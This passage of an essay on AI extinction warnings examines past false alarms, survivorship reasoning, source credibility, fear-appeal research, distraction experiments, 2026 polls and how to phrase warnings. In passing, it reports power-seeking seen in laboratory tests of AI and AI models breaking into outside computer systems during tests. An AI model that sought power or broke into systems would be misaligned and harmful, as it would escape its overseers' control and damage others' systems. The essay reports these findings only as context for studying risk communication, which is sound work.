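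The selection should have favoured the critics, since these were largely their own examples, yet strikingly many were real risks. But the 88 cases are not a random sample of warnings, so no percentage from the list applies to warnings in general. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently. They also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with dangers that governments ignored, but the agency had deliberately collected examples of ignored dangers, so the two groups are not comparable.

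A warning can also pass their test even if it greatly exaggerates the harm. They classed acid rain as a real risk because it had damaged certain sensitive mountain forests, although most American forests were not then known to be suffering. People who dispute extinction from AI often accept that AI is dangerous but object that extinction warnings exaggerate the harm.

### Why past failures say little about extinction

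People remember spectacular errors better than warnings that led to dull but effective laws. If half of all warnings are correct but a failed one is four times as likely to become famous, 80 per cent of famous warnings will be failures. Even an unbiased list of past warnings would not settle whether a forecast about AI resembles those about famine, those about chemicals, or neither.

When people act on a correct warning and prevent the harm, the warning can look like a false alarm. This also gives anyone whose prediction failed an excuse, since they can say that people listened and averted the danger. To support that claim, they must show that the danger was real and that the response was big enough to stop it. Scientists could show this for ozone because they had measured the chlorine in the stratosphere and could compare emissions before and after the Montreal Protocol. Software engineers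 can show it for individual Y2K faults that they found and repaired, but not for the recession that Yardeni expected Y2K to cause.

Nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so every past prediction that people can look up must have failed, however dangerous the world has been. Suppose 1,000 planets each have a civilisation that gets ten separate extinction warnings. If each warning has a 10 per cent chance of coming true, about 349 civilisations survive (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If the chance is 0.1 per cent, about 990 survive. In both cases, historians in every surviving civilisation find that all ten warnings were wrong.

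Philosophers disagree about whether survival is nevertheless evidence of safety. Some say it is not, since nobody could have observed anything else. The philosopher John Leslie replies by imagining a man who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The man could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. If Leslie is right, ten failed warnings favour the lower risk in the example by 990 to 349, a factor of about 2.8, which is some reassurance but much less than ten failures out of ten seem to offer.

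This excuse applies only to warnings of extinction. The famines Ehrlich predicted would have left billions of witnesses, so his failure counts fully against his reasoning. Smaller disasters can also show whether a danger is growing, and forecasts of near-certain extinction by a given date can be proved wrong, though most of the deadlines in today's AI warnings have not passed.

### Mechanisms, measurements and corrections

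Scientists who gave good warnings and those who gave bad ones often had similar standing, so the cases offer little help in deciding whom to believe, but they are more useful for judging arguments. Molina and Rowland described a chain of physical steps that others could check one at a time, long before the ozone layer was badly damaged. Ehrlich measured population growth well but treated farming as if it could hardly improve. A risk advocate who has only a graph of AI capabilities is in Ehrlich's position. Likewise, a critic who cites Ehrlich should be able to say what would prevent an AI disaster, as new varieties of wheat and rice helped prevent famine, because a past rescue does not guarantee another.

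Sagan was right that soot rises when sunlight heats it, but his prediction required more soot, at a greater height, than the fires produced. Warnings based on the forms of power-seeking that researchers have seen in laboratory tests of AI could be wrong for a similar reason, because the danger depends on how often they occur and how far a system could get before people stopped it. Rutherford's error is a reason for caution about dismissing a danger. He had measured his own method correctly, but the danger came from one he had not tried. Tests of today's AI models could mislead in the same way if later systems work differently.

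People could correct the mistakes in all these cases because they survived them. Officials halted the swine flu programme within months, and aircraft measurements settled the question of the Kuwait smoke within weeks. The ozone layer began to recover after governments restricted the gases. If a reassurance about extinction proved wrong, nobody would be left to correct it, which is a good reason to look for evidence at the earlier steps and to act before that evidence is complete. But a mistaken alarm can also do lasting harm, as Ehrlich's did, so anyone who acts on a warning should say in advance what evidence would make them stop.

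## How warnings from prominent people affect the public

The famines Ehrlich predicted never happened, but his book still influenced governments, so a warning can have large effects even if it is wrong. Researchers who study risk communication measure such effects by asking how likely or serious people think a danger is (belief), how much it troubles them (worry), whether they think the speaker is competent and honest (trust), and what they do about it (action). A message can change one of these without changing the others. For example, many smokers believe the warning on the packet but keep smoking.

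Persuading people is different from informing them. A speaker persuades people if they move towards her position. She informs them if their beliefs fit the evidence better than before, even if they all then decide to do nothing. Researchers can check whether people are better informed about the chance of rain by comparing their beliefs with the forecaster's record. Nobody knows the right figure for extinction from AI, so an experiment can show that a message raised people's estimates but not that it left them better informed.

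### Source credibility

In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss, psychologists at Yale, tested how much a source's perceived expertise and trustworthiness affect persuasion. They gave students articles on four disputed questions, attributing the same text to a trusted source for some students and to a distrusted one for others. For an article on whether anyone could yet build a practical nuclear-powered submarine, the trusted source was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and the distrusted one was the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across the four questions, the share of students who moved towards the article's view, minus the share who moved away, was 23 percentage points for the trusted sources and about 7 for the distrusted ones. Students remembered the facts equally well from both.

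Four weeks later, the difference between trusted and distrusted sources had disappeared, because the trusted sources had lost influence and the distrusted ones had gained it. Psychologists call the gain for distrusted sources the sleeper effect. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) attributes it to people forgetting where a message came from. Later experiments reproduced the effect mainly when people learned the source after reading the message, so it may matter little for news stories that open with the speaker's job title.

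Chanthika Pornpitakpan reviewed five decades of research on source credibility in 2004 and concluded that credible sources usually persuade more, though with exceptions. In a 1981 experiment that shows an important exception, Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman told students that their university might introduce a compulsory final examination. Students who thought it would start in ten years, long after they had left, were influenced mostly by whether the proposal came from a distinguished commission or a high-school class. Students who thought it would start the next year, when they might have to take it, paid more attention to the quality of the arguments.

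It is hard to say whether people will judge an extinction warning by its arguments or by who gives it. The personal stakes should make them examine the arguments, but these are technical and most people cannot check them. Even people who want to think carefully may therefore rely on the reputation of the person giving the warning.

AI researchers are at a disadvantage when they warn the public. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a national sample of Americans about scientists in general, climate scientists and AI scientists. Respondents viewed AI scientists the most negatively, largely because they doubted AI scientists' prudence and thought their work was having unintended consequences. An AI scientist who warns of catastrophe confirms that suspicion, which could lead people to believe the warning more but trust the scientist less.

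### Experiments that change the messenger

Few experiments vary who delivers a warning about AI. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) came closest in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, although their subject was the environment. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI saves energy, to read that it consumes huge amounts, or to read nothing. The message came from either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

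The content of the message strongly affected the rating. The negative message lowered it by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist, and the positive message raised it by about 20 points from either. Whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist made a clear difference to only one of the many outcomes, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge, and about one such result would be expected by chance. The negative message also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by about 10 points, although it discussed only energy and emissions.

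This is some evidence that the public doesn't simply follow whoever has the more impressive credentials. But the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions carried scientific authority, and neither messenger was famous. Researchers can also measure energy use, whereas a listener who hears a prediction of extinction has much less to judge it by besides who is speaking.

Studies on topics closer to human extinction varied the speaker and the message together. Field randomly assigned AI experts to read a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* journalist who did not mention existential risk. If Russell's readers had become more worried, his reputation and his arguments could have explained the change equally well. *Paper Summary*, which describes research on communicating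 AI risk to the American and Dutch public, has the same problem. The researchers compared people's answers before and after each of several materials, which included a video of Musk, a CNN clip about Hawking's warning, and articles from Vox and Salon.

A better test would show several groups the same paragraph about extinction, attributed to Hinton for one group, an unknown engineer for another, and the head of an AI company for a third. None of these studies did this, although it would be inexpensive. Claims that famous signatories have frightened the public, or alerted it to the danger, therefore depend on research about other subjects.

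### How a warning grows as it spreads

In experiments, participants see a message once, in isolation, but most people hear a warning after others have repeated, shortened and argued over it. In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues proposed a framework for this process, called the social amplification of risk. Scientists, journalists, campaigners and officials each receive a signal about a danger, select parts of it, add an interpretation and pass it on. Heavy coverage, open disagreement and dramatic language tend to strengthen the signal. The public's reaction then affects prices, laws and whole industries. The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody but led to costly new rules and much stronger opposition to nuclear power.

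The warnings of September 2026 followed this course. They began with a post on X, newspapers merged two people's claims, and falling share prices and a presidential phone call followed. The framework also covers attenuation, in which people pass on a weaker signal than they received, as Trump did when he called the whole thing a hoax.

The framework is a loose explanation because it can fit almost any outcome, since a risk that the public ignores counts as attenuated and a risk that alarms it counts as amplified. Both terms also assume a correct level of concern to compare with. Investigators could estimate the radiation dose from Three Mile Island, but a critic who says that the press has amplified the risk of extinction from AI needs an estimate of that risk, and nobody has a dependable one. Showing that the press amplified a claim is much easier, because anyone can compare what Hubinger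 wrote with what the newspapers printed.

### Fear appeals

A fear appeal describes a threat in order to change what people believe or do. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether such messages work or make people stop listening. The most influential theory, which Kim Witte published in 1992, holds that people first judge how bad the threat is and whether it could happen to them. If it seems serious, they then judge whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out, which psychologists call efficacy. People who think they can do something try to control the danger, while others try to control their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is exaggerating.

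A 1965 experiment at Yale by Howard Leventhal and colleagues shows why it matters whether a warning tells people how to act. The researchers gave students either a frightening or a milder leaflet about tetanus, and gave some of them a map of the campus health centre and advice on fitting a visit into their week. The more frightening leaflet changed attitudes more, but only about 3 per cent of the students without the map and advice got vaccinated, compared with 28 per cent of those who had them.

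Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 127 articles covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. They measured each message's effect as

d = (average of those who saw the message − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

where a positive d means that people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour moved in the direction the message recommended. The last column of the table translates d into a percentage by assuming that people's scores follow a bell curve.

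| Type of message | Samples | Average d | 95% interval | Share of the comparison group below the average person who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 248 | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 61% |
| Includes a statement about efficacy | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 67% |
| No such statement | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 58% |
| Recommends doing something once | 82 | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 67% |
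| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 166 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 58% |
| Concerns the environment or society | 13 | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 | 59% |

The last column would be 50 per cent with no message, so fear appeals have a modest effect. The effect is about twice as large when they include a statement about efficacy, though other differences between the studies could explain part of that gap.

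Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire on average, but the results of individual studies vary. In one experiment by Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella, messages with a strong efficacy statement had an effect of 0.81, while messages with a weak one had an effect of −0.01, with more than 270 people in each sample. More fear did not make messages more persuasive in the 21 samples that compared high with moderate levels, where the difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. If that holds for AI, a speaker who goes from "this could do terrible harm" to "this could kill everyone" may be no more persuasive.

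A 2012 study in the collection, by Kanayo Umeh, varied the credibility of the source. The frightening message had an effect of 0.25 when it came from a highly credible source and 0.06 from a less credible one. With only 134 women in each sample, chance could easily explain the difference.

### From tetanus to extinction

More than four-fifths of the samples concerned health, where a person can act to protect herself. A tetanus injection, for example, protects whoever gets it, whatever everyone else does. A person who fears extinction from AI can write to a legislator or join a campaign, but the result depends on companies and governments in several countries. Few people can honestly promise her that these actions will work, so the lower figure of 0.21 is probably a better guide than 0.43, and even that may be too high. Messages that stressed the severity of a threat but not the audience's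 own risk improved attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour. For about 80 per cent of the samples, researchers measured the result on the same day, so those results do not show whether the effect lasted.

The evidence on messages that mention death is mixed. On the day people saw them, these messages had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages that did not mention death. Tannenbaum and colleagues treat the two effects as equal because their confidence intervals overlap slightly, but that is a strict standard for finding a difference. Compared directly, the effects differ by 0.18, with a standard error of about 0.08, which chance would seldom produce. However, in the few studies that waited between one and fourteen days, the messages that mentioned death did better.

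Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction is a poor subject for a campaign because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, misjudge exponential growth and cannot connect the end of humanity with their own lives. They also say that warnings of existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when messages describe lost jobs, damaged relationships or harm to mental health. They tested messages on just over a thousand people. Trippenbach, Scala and their colleagues all work for campaigning, communications or policy organisations, so they have practical experience of the problem but also a professional interest in the answer. If they are right, advocates may have to choose between the message that moves people most and one about the danger they consider most serious.

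### Agreement among scientists

A signed statement is meant to persuade people both by who signed it and by showing that many experts agree. The best evidence on the effect of messages about expert agreement comes from research on climate change. In 2024 Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues published an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries. Some participants read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Others also read that 88 per cent agree it is a crisis.

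The first message improved people's knowledge of how far scientists agree (d = 0.47). It had only a slight effect on their beliefs about climate change (0.06 to 0.10), an even smaller and uncertain effect on worry (0.05), and no direct effect on support for public action. Adding that scientists consider climate change a crisis made no further difference. The first message worked better on people who had underestimated the agreement, including those who trusted climate scientists less.

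Researchers do not agree that AI is likely to cause human extinction, so a message claiming such a consensus would be false. The closest accurate message would be that 70 per cent of the researchers who answered Grace's survey wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. A list of famous signatories does not show what share of researchers agree, and readers may overestimate it. If they then hear LeCun or Marcus dismiss the warning, they may stop believing that researchers agree at all. In a 2014 experiment on environmental policy, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even modest dissent among scientists reduced Americans' support for action.

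### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Speakers often leave out their doubts for fear that the audience will stop believing them. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust in five experiments on 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of the figures' uncertainty. When the statement gave a numerical range, people noticed the uncertainty and trusted the figure and its source only slightly less. Trust fell more when the statement said only that the true number might be higher or lower.

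Those figures were estimates of the present, but a 2019 study by Lauren Howe and colleagues tested forecasts of sea-level rise. Americans trusted the scientists more when a prediction came with a best and a worst case. The benefit disappeared when the scientists added that storm surges made the full extent of the damage impossible to know. A 2020 review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice similarly found that error ranges and probabilities usually left trust unharmed or even increased it, but disagreement between experts tended to reduce it.

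An honest warning about extinction includes the kinds of uncertainty that damage credibility. Experts disagree, and their estimates of the probability range from nearly zero to nearly one. Hinton's remark that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate resembles the storm-surge message more than the error range. It may have made him somewhat less credible, though not to readers of the many newspapers that left it out. A speaker who wants to inform people still has to include it, because a reader who sees only "10 per cent" will assume a precision that Hinton explicitly disclaimed.

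### The distraction argument

A common complaint about extinction warnings is that they draw attention away from harm that AI already does. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses at length, told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Torben Swoboda and colleagues restated this complaint as a formal argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* so that they could check each part. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

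1. Hype and investment in AI increase.
2. Technology executives dominate discussions of policy while arguing for self-regulation.
3. AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. Political leaders concentrate their proposals for laws on future AI.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from today's real harms. The conclusion follows if both premises are true.

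Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the funding and the worry. Executives have long dominated policy debates in industries such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. Companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands, as Google did when it withdrew an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws against deepfakes but vetoed the bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

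They also reject the second premise, since attention is not a fixed quantity and concern about one risk can spread to others. But they concede that some trade-offs are likely. For example, a rule that makes companies remove biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

This puts the burden of proof back on the critics but does not refute them. A governor who signs some laws against present harms might have signed more if nobody had been talking about extinction, and a few examples cannot settle that. One member of the team, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. Readers can check the reasoning themselves, so his job there matters less than it would if they had only his word.

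### Three experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants saw five news headlines with opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT rewrote real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

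People then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The headlines about existential risk raised the rating of AI's capability to cause such disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The capability rating for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms would have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from them.

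In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a small change in the opposite direction, which chance could easily explain. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they have no consistent evidence that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms.

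Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange because existential harms include human extinction. Perhaps many did not imagine extinction literally, or perhaps a ten-point scale leaves too little room to rate it far above misinformation and job losses.

A rating scale also lets people say they are very worried about every risk without choosing between them. Legislators have a limited number of sitting days and foundations have fixed budgets, so they are more likely to have to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did not study either group, and their participants saw the headlines once rather than over months of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human traits to AI, counts the experiments as evidence against distraction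 in individuals but considers the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention an open question. Researchers could study those effects by comparing how much time committees spend on deepfakes or biased software, and how much money funders give to work on them, before and after a prominent warning.

### What the 2026 polls measured

Americans were worried about AI in 2026, but how many feared extinction depends on how the question was worded. Roser (2026) compared five good surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them, although the size of each group varied a lot with the wording. Many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one.

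The same is true of questions about human survival. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the results of a survey of 2,064 adults that Public First, a research firm, conducted for Politico on 13–15 September, days after Coxon's post. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared on 30 September. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos that asked about several risks.

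| Poll | Answer | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| ABC, *Post* and Ipsos | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |
| Quinnipiac | Very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% |
| Public First | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

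People can quote 73 per cent to show that the public is terrified or 17 per cent to show that it isn't. The highest figure, 73 per cent, does not mean that three-quarters of Americans expect extinction, because a person who thinks it has a 2 per cent chance might sensibly call herself somewhat concerned.

Extinction ranked lower than other dangers when polls asked about both. In the October poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure systems, and 65 per cent saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same ranking of concerns, and says that very few people want AI development to stop completely, though most want it to slow down.

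None of this evidence shows that famous speakers caused the fear. The longest regular series of polls comes from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37 per cent in 2021, 38 in 2022, 52 in 2023, 51 in 2024, 50 in 2025 and 52 in June 2026. Almost all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023. The pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared in that interval, but so did ChatGPT, which gave millions of people their first direct experience of the technology. A yearly poll cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT. Concern then stayed level for three years while the warnings continued.

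Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after the September episode. Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (2026) reported that in March, 55 per cent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. At the end of September, after three weeks of headlines about extinction, the figure was 53 per cent, a change within the margin of error. The question concerns daily life, so people could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a rapid rise in concern that same month, and reports that 53 per cent of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. Even a sharp rise straight after a warning would have several possible causes, including the break-ins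 the speakers were talking about.

The polls also suggest that the public doesn't simply believe what the industry's leaders say. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. People may be afraid partly because they distrust those in charge. If so, a warning from an AI executive could frighten them even if they don't see the executive as an authority.

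### How to state a warning

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research for governments, has long had to describe dangers that scientists understand to different degrees. Its reports use one scale for confidence and another for likelihood. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Likelihood terms stand for ranges of probability. "Very likely" means at least 90 per cent, "unlikely" at most 33 per cent and "very unlikely" at most 10 per cent. Report writers are supposed to use these terms only when the evidence can support a probability. The two scales separate how probable an event is from how much is known about it, as Lohn's measures of belief and plausibility also try to do.

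By these rules, a claim about extinction from AI would get a low confidence rating and no likelihood word, because the evidence is limited and experts disagree. A likelihood word alone would also mislead. Five per cent, the median in Grace's survey, counts as "very unlikely", which sounds reassuring, but few people would board an aircraft with a 5 per cent chance of crashing. David Budescu and colleagues found that readers take the panel's terms to mean probabilities much closer to 50 per cent than the panel intends, and that printing the numbers beside the words reduces this error.

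The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is the nearest equivalent for AI. According to Davila Montenegro, the report says that experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI, and that the evidence has serious gaps. It leaves open when this might happen and what form it would take, but accepts that people may have to start preparing early. Readers learn more about the state of knowledge from this than from a percentage, although a percentage is easier to quote.

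Davila Montenegro advises editors to say in an article's opening paragraphs whether an alarming claim is a laboratory result, an expert's forecast or a hypothetical scenario, and to keep words such as "could" in the headline. Davila Montenegro also advises writers to ask what connects the ability a system has shown to the predicted harm, to explain whether a probability is a personal judgement or comes from a model, and to disclose the speaker's interests, though an interest does not prove insincerity.

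Coxon's warning that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade is a good test of these rules. A news report that followed them might read:

Jacob Coxon, who spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic, says that people building the technology believe it could kill every human being before the end of the decade. He says he left Anthropic before his shares vested. His claim about extinction is an account of other people's opinions, not the result of an experiment or calculation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agrees with him. Hubinger's personal judgement is that the chance is more than 10 per cent within ten years, though he calls the risk from current models low. Other leading researchers, including Yann LeCun, reject such forecasts. AI models have broken into outside computer systems during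 tests, but no test has shown that a model could or would cause human extinction.

The headline could be "Former Anthropic researcher says colleagues believe AI could cause human extinction". This keeps the "could" and makes clear that the news is what some people believe.

This version is several times longer than the original sentence and would probably not have spread as far. It is still alarming, since it reports that a senior safety researcher at a leading company sees at least a one in ten chance of everyone dying. Readers can also tell which parts to question and whom to ask. But it doesn't give them anything to do, and research on fear appeals suggests that many will therefore do nothing. A campaigner could add a specific request, such as asking a member of Congress to support or oppose the bill to suspend AI development. A reporter would usually leave that out, because a reporter's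 job is to inform.
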